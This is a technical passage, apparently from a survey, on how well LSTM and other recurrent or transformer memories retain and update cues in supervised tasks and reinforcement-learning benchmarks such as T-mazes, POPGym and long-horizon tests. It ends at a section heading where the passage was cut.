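A further experiment suggests that these limits do not arise only because old words carry little information about new ones. Khandelwal and colleagues added a cache, which stores past hidden states and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. Without the cache, perplexity on words that occurred only in the distant text was 28% higher for newspapers and 53% higher for Wikipedia, so that text contained useful details that the LSTM had failed to retain. However, the cache worsened predictions of words that had not occurred before.

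### Newer gated designs

Beck and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, redesigned the LSTM with two new cells. The scalar version, sLSTM, replaces the sigmoid of the input gate with an exponential, so the gate can take values far above 1. It keeps the result in range by carrying a second number, the normalizer $n_t$:

$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t z_t, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\, \frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

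where $z_t$ is the candidate. Suppose the cell holds +1 with $n = 1$, and a new cue of −1 arrives while the forget gate stays at 1. In a classic LSTM with the input gate fully open, the two cues cancel to 0. If the exponential gate opens to 148 (that is, $e^5$), then $c$ becomes −147 and $n$ becomes 149, so the cell reads −0.99. It has overwritten the old cue without closing the forget gate. The change has a cost for counting, because $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of past candidates and cannot leave their range. A GRU's state has the same limitation.

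The matrix version, mLSTM, addresses the amount of storage. Its memory is a square table $C_t$, and it writes by adding the product of a value vector $v_t$ and a key vector $k_t$:

$$C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

To read from the table, the layer multiplies it by a query vector $q_t$ and rescales the result. If the stored keys are at right angles to one another, a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored with that key. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), the state holds $d^2 + d$ numbers for a layer of width $d$. At a width of 128, that is 16,512 numbers, compared with 256 for a classic LSTM layer. The state still has a fixed size, and at that width at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another.

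The mLSTM also drops the connections from the hidden state back into the gates and the cell, which lets a computer process a whole training sequence in parallel. A single mLSTM layer therefore cannot use its stored contents to control what it writes to memory, unlike the 1997 LSTM, which did so when it learned the order of two symbols. The sLSTM keeps these connections, and xLSTM networks can stack both kinds of layer. Researchers have since used xLSTM as the memory of reinforcement learning agents.

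Newer recurrent networks remain sensitive to their starting values. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) tests a linear network that must output the input from a fixed number of steps earlier, for instance 1,300 steps back in a sequence of 1,500. Regularly spaced starting values worked better than random ones, and the advantage grew as neighbouring inputs became more alike. Matching the starting values to the true delay worked best, but a poor guess at the delay still worked fairly well. These results and Song's 2026 forecasting experiments, in which a gated network stopped improving earlier than a linear one, suggest that training still doesn't reliably find long time scales by itself.

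### Supplied answers and earned rewards

Task 2c gives an idea of how much training an LSTM needs to learn to remember under good conditions. Its longest sequences average 1,014 steps, so 49,000 of them contain about 50 million steps, and every sequence ends with the correct answer. An agent has to generate its own sequences. Its reward evaluates only the action it took, and early in training it may seldom reach the point where the memory would be useful. An LSTM that fails to store something over 500 steps when given the answers is therefore unlikely to learn the same storage from rewards. Success with supplied answers is much weaker evidence that an agent would succeed, because it doesn't test exploration.

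Failures on these tasks don't always carry over to decision-making either, because an agent can change what it sees. It can walk back to check a sign it has forgotten, or take a shorter route so that it has to remember the sign for less time. A network that reads a fixed sequence can do neither. In the text experiments, each predicted word also contributes only a little to the training objective, and most words depend on recent context. Training therefore does little to make the network preserve one detail from 500 tokens ago, whereas in a T-maze, doing better than guessing depends entirely on one such detail.

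## Reinforcement learning tests of holding one cue

The T-maze requires an agent to remember a single bit, and an LSTM cell with weights set by hand can do that for thousands of steps. LSTM agents that learn the task from rewards do far worse. They have begun to fail at corridor lengths ranging from about 50 to 600 steps, depending on the noise in their observations, the learning algorithm and the amount of training.

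### The first LSTM agents

Bakker gave his network three memory cells with forget gates, alongside 12 ordinary hidden units. The network estimated a value for each of the four actions, and the agent picked actions at random, favoring those with higher values.

These estimates are hard to learn when the reward is far away, because good and bad actions have nearly equal values. Bakker used a discount factor of 0.98, so for an agent that follows the best route from 40 steps away from the junction, the reward of 4 has a discounted value of 1.78. A step west delays the reward by two steps and lowers that value to 1.71. He used advantage learning, which widens this gap by a factor of ten, so that errors in the estimates are less likely to hide it.

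Bakker also controlled where the agent explored. A second network, which received only the current observation, learned to predict how large the errors in the value estimates would be at that point and shortly afterwards. The agent acted more randomly where the predicted errors were large, so it learned to walk steadily along the corridor and try both turns at the junction. He considered this crucial because the agent can extract the relevant observation much more easily once its walks all look alike.

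Bakker trained ten agents at each corridor length and counted a run as a success if the agent turned the correct way more than 80% of the time while still exploring. All ten runs succeeded at lengths up to 50 steps, and the number of successes fell gradually between 50 and 70 steps. Two other agents, which differed only in their memory and its training, succeeded only in much shorter corridors. One had a simple recurrent network. The other had a table of values and one memory bit that it could switch on or off, which is all the storage the maze requires, and it did worst. He suspected that it failed because its learning rule computes no gradient with respect to past events.

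Bakker's LSTM agents remembered for much longer in a task that required balancing a pole on a cart without seeing how fast either was moving. In some episodes the actions for pushing left and right were swapped, and an input showed which mode applied for only the first 50 steps. Two of ten runs learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both modes, and the other eight learned to do so for hundreds or thousands of steps. Bakker noted that the delays in this task start short, because an untrained agent drops the pole soon after the signal disappears, and grow as the agent improves. In the T-maze, the delays are longest early in training because an untrained agent wanders.

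### Noise along the corridor

In *AMRL*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2020) tested how irrelevant observations affect an LSTM agent. They trained LSTMs with 256 cells in 100-step corridors, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves the policy in small steps.

In the simplest version, the environment moved the agent forward automatically, and the agent's only decision was which way to turn, for a reward of 4 or −3. Every corridor observation was a vector of zeros. The LSTM agents solved this task within 50,000 steps, though more slowly than agents with other types of memory. When Beck and colleagues appended a random value of 1 or −1 to each observation and changed nothing else, the LSTM agents failed.

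In a harder version, the agent had to reproduce the random value at each step to advance, and it earned 0.1 each time it did. The best possible return was 13.9, of which 9.9 came from advancing. An agent that advances perfectly and guesses the turn earns $9.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = 10.4$ on average. The LSTM and the other existing memory designs reached at most 10.4, so they had learned the short-term task but nothing about the sign.

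In a corridor of zeros, the two kinds of episode differ only in the sign, and any trace of it left in the recurrent state is enough to tell them apart. Random observations bury that trace, which is the input weight conflict again, now in a cell that also forgets. Suppose that a cue of size 1 enters a cell, that $k$ random values of 1 or −1 follow, and that the input gate admits all of them equally. If the forget gate stays at $f$, the squared size of the cue in the cell, divided by the average squared size of the noise, is

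$$\frac{f^{2k}(1-f^2)}{1-f^{2k}}$$

For $f = 1$ the ratio is $1/k$. After 100 steps it is 0.01 for $f = 1$, 0.003 for $f = 0.99$ and about $10^{-28}$ for the common starting value of 0.73. Only an input gate that closes after the cue prevents this decline.

Beck and colleagues measured such a ratio in freshly initialised networks. They fed in a pulse followed by zeros, then a pulse followed by random zeros and ones, and compared the squared outputs. In LSTMs the ratio fell roughly exponentially with time. They also measured how strongly the pulse affected later outputs, since the training signal travels the same path in reverse. That effect faded at a similar rate with and without noise, so vanishing gradients alone don't explain why noise does so much harm. These networks were untrained, and a trained input gate could behave quite differently.

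The remedy keeps the LSTM but sends half of its hidden state through a running average or maximum over all past steps. The result does not depend on the order of the steps, and the training signal passes through without shrinking. Agents with this memory learned the noisy maze about as fast as the clean one and came close to 13.9 on the harder version. The same pattern appeared in Minecraft mazes, where LSTM agents failed completely once the images were noisy.

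These results seem to contradict Bakker, who replaced two of the three corridor bits with random numbers between 0 and 1 and found that his LSTM agents performed almost as well. His corridors were shorter, his learning algorithm was different, and his directed exploration reduced other variation between episodes. Noise probably slows learning rather than preventing it, so the outcome would depend on how long training continues. How long the cue lasts may matter too. In another Minecraft task, the floor was red or green for 48 steps and then grey for 96, and all the agents, including those with plain LSTMs, learned to remember the colour.

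Plain LSTM agents trained with PPO have not learned to solve longer noisy corridors. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) used a noisy T-maze of 1,000 steps, and neither the LSTM agents nor those with Beck and colleagues' memory learned it, even with backpropagation through 1,000 steps.

### Memory length and credit assignment length

A T-maze can be hard because the agent must remember something for a long time, or because the reward for an action comes much later. Ni and colleagues defined a length to measure each difficulty.

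The reward memory length of a task is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ observations, with the actions between them, predict the next reward as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid h^{(n)}, a]$$

Here $h$ is the interaction history, $h^{(n)}$ is the part of it that covers the last $n$ observations, $a$ is the action and $r$ the reward, and the equality must hold for every history and action. The transition memory length is the same quantity for the next observation. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations, again with the actions between them, that determines its choices. Ni and colleagues prove that the optimal policy with the shortest memory satisfies

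$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{transit}})$$

where $l_{\text{value}}$ is the number of recent observations needed to predict the policy's total future reward.

For the left inequality, if the value needed a shorter history than the policy, an agent could choose the action with the highest value from that shorter history and do at least as well. This would contradict the assumption that the policy has the shortest memory. For the right inequality, the value depends on future rewards, future observations and the policy's later actions. The next action depends on $l_{\text{mem}}$ observations, one of which is still in the future, so the value depends on at most the last $\max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}, l_{\text{mem}}-1)$ steps. By the left inequality, $l_{\text{mem}}$ is also at most this maximum, so $l_{\text{mem}}-1$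 cannot be the largest term. Both $l_{\text{mem}}$ and $l_{\text{value}}$ are therefore at most $\max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}})$.

The bound is useful because one can often read the reward and transition lengths off a task's rules without knowing the optimal policy. But the bound can be very loose. In the card game Repeat First, the agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the first card it saw, up to 831 steps earlier. The reward memory length is the whole episode, but a memory of two steps is enough because the agent can copy its previous action.

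The credit assignment length for a given history is the smallest $n$ for which the best action earns strictly more over the next $n$ rewards than any action not tied for best. A policy's length is the longest over the histories it meets, and a task's length is the shortest among its optimal policies. If the only reward comes at the end of $T$ steps, the length is $T$.

| Task | Longest episode $T$ | Memory an optimal policy needs | Credit assignment length |
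|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker's T-maze | 70 | $T$ | $T$ |
| Beck and colleagues' clean T-maze | 100 | $T$ | 1 |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniGrid-Memory, a grid maze | 1,445 | at most 51 | at most 51 |

Grid mazes such as MiniGrid-Memory show that episode length is a poor guide to difficulty. An agent may take up to 1,445 steps, but one that plays well needs to remember the cue for no more than 51 steps.

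Ni and colleagues acknowledge that neither definition covers the number of bits to store or the noise in the observations. The credit assignment length also does not cover learning what to remember, because opening an input gate is not an action. A task can therefore have a credit assignment length of 1 even though the error has to travel back across the whole episode to the step where the network should have stored the cue.

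### The passive and active mazes

Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes that separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the passive maze, the agent starts where it can see the sign that shows which way to turn, and the corridor is $T-1$ steps long. The agent loses $1/(T-1)$ for each step in the corridor that leaves it behind schedule, and it earns 1 for reaching the goal at the last step. In the active maze, the sign is one square to the left of the start, and the schedule leaves exactly enough time to go and read it.

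In the passive maze with $T=5$, a right move at the first step has no penalty and any other move has an immediate penalty of 0.25, so the credit assignment length at that step is 1. At the junction, the correct turn gives an immediate reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives 0. The agent must remember the sign until the last step, so the memory length is 5.

In the active maze, an agent that first steps left sees the sign, walks right for three steps and turns correctly, earning rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. An agent that first steps right reaches the junction two steps early, waits there and guesses which way to turn, earning 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 0.5 on average. The expected rewards from the two first steps differ only at the fifth step, so both the memory length and the credit assignment length are 5.

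The active maze has a further difficulty that the definition doesn't cover. Fetching the sign brings no extra reward until the agent can remember it and use it at the junction, but the agent can't learn to use the sign until it has fetched it several times.

### What the agents learned

Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers, each with 128 hidden units and one, two or four layers, and reported results for the best depth. The networks processed whole episodes during training, so truncated backpropagation through time cannot explain any failure. In the mazes, the researchers used double Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward of each action. They trained ten runs per setting, each until it converged or reached 10 million steps.

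In the passive maze, transformer agents succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to falter at 250 steps, where their average return fell below the 0.5 that an agent earns by walking straight and guessing. Forgetting the sign cannot fully explain this result, because the agents also failed to walk the corridor reliably, which requires no memory. Training a recurrent network to estimate values over such long episodes apparently disrupted this simple part of the policy too.

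In the active maze, both LSTM and transformer agents failed at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because transformers had shown enough memory in the passive maze and their positive returns showed that they could reach the junction. Too little training may also have contributed, since agents trained for 4,000 episodes in the active maze and 8,000 in the passive one. At around 100 steps, transformers did better than LSTMs. A second layer helped transformers at that length, but four layers worked no better than two, and adding LSTM layers made little difference.

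Results were similar but weaker on two tasks with images. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for immediate rewards, then must pick the door of that colour out of three. Transformer agents chose the right door slightly more often than LSTM agents once the delay exceeded 120 steps, but their success rate stayed close to the one-third expected from guessing. A longer apple phase reduces the share of the total reward that depends on the colour, which gives the agent less reason to remember it. At 1,000 steps, about 30% of the LSTM runs failed with invalid gradients. In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door, and both kinds of agent struggled at 250 steps.

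The ranking reversed on tasks that need little memory. Ni and colleagues hid either the positions or the velocities of simulated robots. An agent can largely recover the hidden values from a few recent observations. On most of these tasks, LSTM agents needed less data to learn than transformer agents in runs of 1.5 million steps. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) also found that LSTMs did best, using sequences of 160 steps. Transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, scored slightly worse and took longer to train, though more tuning might have helped them.

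### Later runs with LSTM agents

In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran modified versions of both mazes at lengths from 200 to 600. Their agents observed their own position in the corridor and trained for 80,000 episodes, ten times as many as in Ni and colleagues' passive maze, with a tenth of the learning rate. LSTM agents still did worse as the passive maze grew longer, while transformer agents solved every length.

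In the active maze, the LSTM agents kept up with the best method to 400 steps but declined at 600. The 250 steps at which LSTMs failed in 2023 were therefore not a fixed limit, even when a task requires both long-term memory and long-term credit assignment. The comparison with 2023 is loose, however, because Hwang and colleagues blocked the agent's first move towards the junction, which removes the temptation to rush ahead, and showed a false sign at the start. They also report the better of two runs, so their results show how well an LSTM agent can do but not how often it does so.

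Hwang and colleagues designed a much simpler memory, which adds up a learned code for each step:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + E(x_t)$$

The network $E$ turns each observation, action and reward into a vector. The agent sums these vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length before using it. This is close to an LSTM cell whose forget and input gates are fixed at 1, and $E$ can output almost nothing for uninformative steps. The agent maintained its performance at every length in both mazes. In the passive maze it remembered the sign for 600 steps, while the LSTM's performance declined under the same learning algorithm.

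How hard LSTMs are to train varies across other tests. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) found that LSTM agents struggled in a T-maze of only 50 steps, where other gated networks did better, and that GRU agents also struggled at 100 steps. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LSTM agents were perfect on most tasks that required only retention, but succeeded about half the time in one setting that three other memory designs solved. For short corridors with repeated cues, *ALER* (2026) reports success rates at or near 1.00 for both LSTM agents and agents with the state-space model S5, so these mazes do not show a clear difference between the two designs.

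### Why 250 steps here and 1,000 in 1997

In the 1997 supervised tests, an LSTM learned to hold a symbol over 1,000 distractors. That result is compatible with a failure at 250 steps in a maze, because the supervised training conditions were much easier.

A maze agent receives only the reward for the turn it takes, not the correct answer. For earlier steps, its training target uses the network's own estimate of future reward, which shifts as the network learns. In a 250-step episode, only one decision depends on the sign, and errors in the other 249 value estimates interfere with learning that decision because they change the same weights.

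The agent's own mistakes also spoil its training data. In Ni and colleagues' passive maze, a single wrong step puts the agent behind schedule for good. It arrives at the junction when no time is left to turn, and the episode contains no evidence about what the sign meant. The agent acts randomly at first, and the share of random actions falls over the first tenth of training to $1/T$. The chance that an episode then contains no random action is

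$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^{T} \approx 0.37$$

With a fixed share of 1%, the chance at 1,500 steps would be about 3 in 10 million. Ni and colleagues describe this schedule as critical. Even with it, informative episodes are scarce until the agent has learned to walk straight, whereas every sequence given to the 1997 network was informative from the start. That network was also trained on 49,000 sequences to bridge 1,000 steps. The maze agents had at most 8,000 episodes, though they could train on each one repeatedly.

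The starting values of the gates differ as well, since the 1997 cell had no forget gate to erase its content. Ni and colleagues list the sizes and depths of their LSTMs but not the forget-gate bias. If the gates began at the common value of 0.73, about $10^{-34}$ of the sign would remain after 250 steps, and the error passed back to the start through the cells would shrink by the same factor. Tallec and Ollivier's rule would set the largest bias to $\log 249 \approx 5.5$, which would leave 37% of the content after 250 steps.

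Sparse feedback and random actions cannot be enough to cause the LSTM agents' failure at 250 steps in the passive maze, because transformer agents with the same rewards and exploration schedule solved it at 1,500. Something about training the LSTM must contribute. The success of Hwang and colleagues' running sum suggests that the gates are part of the problem, because a sum retains everything from the start. This evidence is not conclusive, since the sum also lacks the feedback from hidden state to gates that can make an LSTM's gradients explode. Running Ni and colleagues' maze with LSTMs that differ only in their forget-gate bias would test the gates directly.

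Ni and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lambrechts and colleagues that tried better starting values in shorter mazes. Lambrechts and colleagues prepared recurrent networks before training to have many stable states, and tested agents in T-mazes of up to 200 steps.

In the active maze, the gates can only be part of the story, since transformers have none and failed there too.

### The longest corridors

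In these studies, the longest T-maze that agents learned from their own rewards has 10,000 steps (*Memo*, 2025). The *Memo* agent uses a transformer that periodically writes summaries of its past and keeps all of them. It could only move forward in the corridor, which made exploration easy. A variant that passes a fixed-size summary from segment to segment, as a recurrent network does, was less stable. It reached the maximum reward but never held it for three successive checkpoints.

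In *ELMUR*, Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025) report perfect success in corridors of a million steps. Their agent is a transformer that reads ten steps at a time and carries a small set of memory slots from one segment to the next. It learned by imitating demonstrations only three segments long, then ran in far longer corridors. Because each training step supplied the correct action, this result belongs with the supervised tests as a test of learning. Cherepanov and colleagues left out agents that learn online from rewards because the training budgets would not be comparable.

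The slots explain how a memory trained on 30 steps can last for a million. After each segment, the agent updates only the slot that has gone longest without a change, and the others keep their content exactly. Once all the slots are full, the update blends new content into the old:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \lambda u + (1-\lambda)\, m_{\text{old}}$$

The proposed content $u$ itself depends on the slot's old content, so the network can learn to write the cue back into the slot.

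An LSTM with a forget gate can learn to hold a cue through short training episodes and still lose it in longer ones. A gate value of 0.98 keeps 55% of the stored cue after 30 steps, which is enough to choose the right turn, so training does little to raise the value further. After 1,000 steps, the same gate value leaves about two billionths of the cue.

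## Reinforcement learning tests of updating memory and running longer

In a T-maze with one sign, an agent must keep a single cue in memory unchanged, and transformer agents do this better than LSTM agents over a few hundred steps. LSTM agents do better when each new cue cancels the last one. When agents run for much longer than they did in training, recurrent memories tend to keep working, while some memories that grow with the history break down.

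### A cue that replaces the last one

Oleg Shchendrigin and colleagues built the Endless T-Maze for *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. The maze is a chain of corridors, each ending in a junction. At the start of a corridor the agent sees a cue, (1, 0) for left or (0, 1) for right, which applies only to the next junction. One step later the cue becomes (0, 0), and the agent then sees only its relative position in the corridor. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one, with penalties of 0.01 to discourage delay. An episode succeeds only if the agent gets through every corridor, so an agent that guesses succeeds with probability $(1/2)^n$ for $n$ corridors, or about 0.001 for ten.

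The experiments compared an LSTM agent, trained with PPO, with three other memory designs. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores past inputs as traces that fade exponentially. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a matrix and learns at each step which entries to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer with added gates that stabilise its training. A fifth agent had no memory. Every agent trained for two million steps. The table gives the share of successful episodes for corridors of up to ten steps.

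| Corridors | Corridor length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | always 10 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10 | always 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | random, 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 10 | random, 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With ten corridors of random length, the LSTM agent succeeded in every episode, the transformer in 1% and the two structured memories in none. The LSTM's lower scores in corridors of constant length are probably due to chance in training. Shchendrigin and colleagues describe ten runs per setting, but they give a standard error of 0.31 for the score of 0.69. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard error above 0.17. An error of 0.31 fits two or three runs, one of which failed.

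A simple trace shows why random lengths are hard for a memory that fades at a constant rate. Code each cue $c$ as +1 or −1, multiply the trace by $\lambda$ at every step, and suppose that the cues arrive $k$ steps apart. At the $n$th junction the trace is

$$\lambda^k\left(c_n + \lambda^k c_{n-1} + \lambda^{2k} c_{n-2} + \dots\right)$$

When cues arrive $k$ steps apart, the latest one outweighs all the earlier ones together if $\lambda^k < \tfrac{1}{2}$. For $k = 10$, $\lambda = 0.9$ is small enough. But if the cues arrive one step apart, four old cues have a combined weight of $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 3.1$, against 1 for the new one. Only a $\lambda$ below ½ prevents this in every case, and it shrinks a cue to less than a thousandth over ten steps. FFM combines many decay rates, so this arithmetic describes it only loosely. An LSTM cell avoids the trade-off because its forget gate can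 drop to 0 whenever a cue appears.

The transformer's result provides little evidence about replacing cues, because the transformer did no better than guessing even with one corridor. Its attention covered the last 100 steps, which is longer than the corridor, so it had access to the cue but did not learn to use it. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that it trains unstably when rewards are sparse. Transformers trained with other methods have held a cue for 1,500 steps.

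To find out which part of the LSTM mattered, Shchendrigin and colleagues replaced it with a simple recurrent network and with a GRU, using corridors of constant length. The simple network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU still worked when they changed the number of corridors after training, and to some extent when they changed the length, but the LSTM performed better on new lengths. They conclude that gates are essential and that a learned forgetting mechanism gives the LSTM its advantage. The evidence for gates is strong, but the LSTM's advantage over the GRU is harder to explain by learned forgetting, because a GRU can also replace its whole state in one step. The difference might come from how easily each network trains on this maze.

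The corridors are so short that even an LSTM with the common starting value for its forget gate retains 4% of a cue after ten steps. The maze therefore tests whether an agent learns to clear its memory but hardly tests whether it can retain information. LSTM agents trained on random lengths up to five generalized only partly to corridors of length ten.

### Keeping track of several objects

Color-Cubes, from the same study, requires an agent to update one part of its memory and keep the rest. The agent moves on a small grid containing cubes of different colours. It learns a target colour and the position and colour of every cube, and must then walk to the target cube and interact with it. Meanwhile, the other cubes may jump to new cells. After a successful interaction, the target cube moves and the agent receives a new target.

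In the trivial version, with one cube and one target, the LSTM agent succeeded in 52% of episodes. FFM, SHM and the transformer all reached 100%, and the agent without memory never succeeded. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may be less robust in grid worlds. The transformer's success also fits its supposed trouble with sparse rewards, because this task gives frequent feedback by penalising every step away from the target.

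The medium and extreme versions have three cubes, three targets in a row and a grid of 25 cells. Every agent scored zero on both. In the medium version a cube jumps with probability 0.3 at each step, and the agent sees all the positions and colours again after each jump. These updates come every three or four steps on average, so the agent rarely has to remember anything for long. There are 13,800 ways to place three distinct cubes on 25 cells, so storing the arrangement takes about 14 bits, which is little for a network with 128 cells. In the extreme version the updates omit the colours, so the agent has to work out which cube moved by comparing the new positions with the old ones.

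Memory length and storage don't easily explain the zero scores in the medium version. The agents may have failed to learn how to match a colour to a position, or two million steps may not have been enough to find three targets in a row. Testing another agent that sees the full state at every step would help to identify the cause, because if it also scored zero, the failure would have little to do with memory.

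### Broad comparisons of recurrent agents

Recurrent agents lost to specialised methods in many earlier comparisons, but Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) argued in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that those agents were often badly built. They built their own model-free recurrent agent, which learns a policy without learning a model of its world, and tested it on 21 environments that the inventors of six specialised methods had used. It learned faster and reached a higher final score than the specialised methods on 18 of them.

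Performance depended on several design choices. Many earlier agents used one recurrent network for both the policy and the value estimates. Ni and colleagues found that this sharing increased the size of the gradients and hindered learning, and that separate networks worked better. Giving the network the previous reward as well as the previous observation and action raised returns by up to 30%. The underlying learning algorithm and the length of the training sequences also affected performance. Earlier studies had used sequences of 1 to 2,048 steps, and almost no two had built their agents the same way.

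The best settings that Ni and colleagues found used an LSTM for four of the six groups of tasks and a GRU for the other two, so the study supports recurrent agents in general. Many of its tasks also hide something that stays constant throughout an episode, such as the goal or the friction of a robot's joints. Once an agent has identified what is hidden, it has no reason to revise it.

*POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) was designed to test a wider range of memory skills and compare more kinds of memory. It has 15 environments, each with at least three levels of difficulty, and 13 memory models. The total reward of an episode always lies between −1 and 1, so scores on different tasks are comparable. Most environments are small enough to train on in under two hours on one ordinary graphics card.

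The tasks differ in what the memory must do. In Repeat First, the agent keeps one of four values (two bits). In Repeat Previous, it must output the value it saw $k$ steps ago, so it has to hold the last $k$ values ($2k$ bits) and discard the oldest at every step. Count Recall requires a running count for every kind of card. In Concentration, the agent turns over pairs of cards and must remember their values and positions. The pole-balancing tasks need only a short memory, but the noisy versions require the agent to average over many observations.

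Morad and colleagues included a few mazes but were wary of them, because an agent without memory can explore a maze quite well by following a wall. The randomness in its actions frees it from loops. In theory, storing two past locations is enough to explore any maze. Their results confirmed that memoryless agents can compete with agents that have memory on some navigation tasks, so a high score in a maze is weak evidence of memory.

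*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) reports that the GRU did best overall in the original POPGym tests, and it used a GRU agent to generate its training data for the benchmark. The LSTM ranked lower even though it can count more reliably than a GRU. One possible reason is that GRUs are easier to train, as Collins and colleagues found for one-layer networks on supervised tasks.

The settings may also have influenced the ranking. Tao and colleagues point out that many benchmark studies keep the default settings of PPO. Memory seemed not to help with games such as Battleship in POPGym, but it did help in their own benchmark, POBAX, once they had searched for good settings. In one maze, agents generally did better when they collected the same total experience from 256 parallel copies of the environment instead of 64. Wider networks also helped, with diminishing gains.

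POBAX includes only "memory improvable" tasks, which have a clear gap between the score of an agent trained on the partial observations and a higher reference score. An agent with a memory should score somewhere between the two. In most tasks, the reference score comes from an agent trained on more complete information. In a version of the survival game Crafter, for example, that agent can see its inventory, which the other agents must remember. For Battleship, the reference is the average score of a program that plays from the exact belief state.

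Tao and colleagues tested three memory agents with 30 runs each: a GRU trained with PPO, the same agent with an extra training objective based on two estimates of future reward, and a transformer. On every task, all three did better than the agent without memory and worse than the agent with more information. This design shows both that memory is useful and that the task can be learned, which Color-Cubes leaves open. But none of the agents used an LSTM, and the T-maze in the suite is only ten steps long.

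### Running for eight times the training length

Researchers normally test agents on episodes as long as those used in training. But a robot or game agent may have to run for far longer, and a memory that works for 500 steps may not work for 4,000. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, froze their weights, and ran them for 4,000 steps without resetting their memories.

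The long runs used two tasks. In Key-to-Door, the agent searches a dark room of 8 by 8 squares for a hidden key and then a hidden door. It makes repeated attempts of up to 50 actions each, with the key and door in the same places, so it should search once and then walk straight to them. In MazeRunner, the agent must reach three goals in order in an unfamiliar maze. It senses only its own position, the coordinates of the goals and its distance to the nearest wall in each of four directions. The maze also scrambles the agent's controls, so it has to learn what each action does.

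The agents differed only in their memory:

- The GRU had three layers of 256 units.
- The full-history transformer kept a record of every step.
- Memo, the transformer from the 10,000-step T-maze, added a summary of four vectors after every 32 steps and kept all of them.
- Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), the new design, is a transformer that sees the latest steps, up to 32, and one summary of four vectors. After 32 steps it writes a new summary from the old one and those steps, and then discards both.

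Wang and colleagues also tested two variants of RSM, one without the summary and one that adds each new summary to the old one. The table gives the number of doors or goals reached per 500 steps, averaged over three training runs.

| Memory | Size at step 4,000 | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 steps | Goals, first 500 steps | Goals, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
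| Full-history transformer | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Memo | 3.2 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| RSM | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| RSM, summaries added | 250 KB | 29.8 | 45.2 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| RSM, no summary | 250 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 19.2 |

In the first 500 steps of Key-to-Door, the GRU, the full-history transformer, Memo and RSM opened almost the same number of doors. By the end, RSM was opening more than four times as many as Memo. The GRU and RSM improved because the first 500 steps include the initial search. The full-history transformer opened hardly more doors at the end than at the beginning, even though it no longer had to search.

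The models with growing memories were tested on histories up to eight times as long as any in training. Memo's accumulated summaries caused its decline. When Wang and colleagues wiped its memory before every attempt in MazeRunner, it reached 22.2 goals in the last 500 steps instead of 1.8. The full-history transformer declined even when they wiped its memory, so its long history cannot be the only cause. A transformer limited to its latest 40 steps also fell from 24.1 doors to 4.9, but it was receiving step numbers that had never occurred in training.

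A GRU updates the same 768 numbers in the same way at step 4,000 as at step 40, so running longer does not by itself push its input outside the training range. Its state can still drift to values rarely seen in training, but here it evidently did not drift far enough to do much harm. In MazeRunner, wiping the GRU's memory before each attempt lowered its score by about three goals, so the memory was carrying useful information from one attempt to the next.

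When RSM adds each new summary to the old one instead of overwriting it, nothing removes old content. In MazeRunner, the summed version kept moving in one direction and became tens of times larger than the overwritten one, and the score fell from 20.8 goals to 5.0. The 1997 LSTM, which had no forget gate, failed on continual input for much the same reason.

Wang and colleagues did not test an LSTM, and the GRU results may not fully carry over to one. An LSTM that kept a little of every attempt could drift over 4,000 steps in a way that a GRU cannot, because the GRU's state is bounded.

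The GRU also has weaknesses at the training length. On a counting task from POPGym, with 104 cards of four kinds, it answered about 93% of questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for the full-history transformer and 98.9% for RSM. Every type of memory scored perfectly in a T-maze with a 128-step corridor.

### When the task changes without notice

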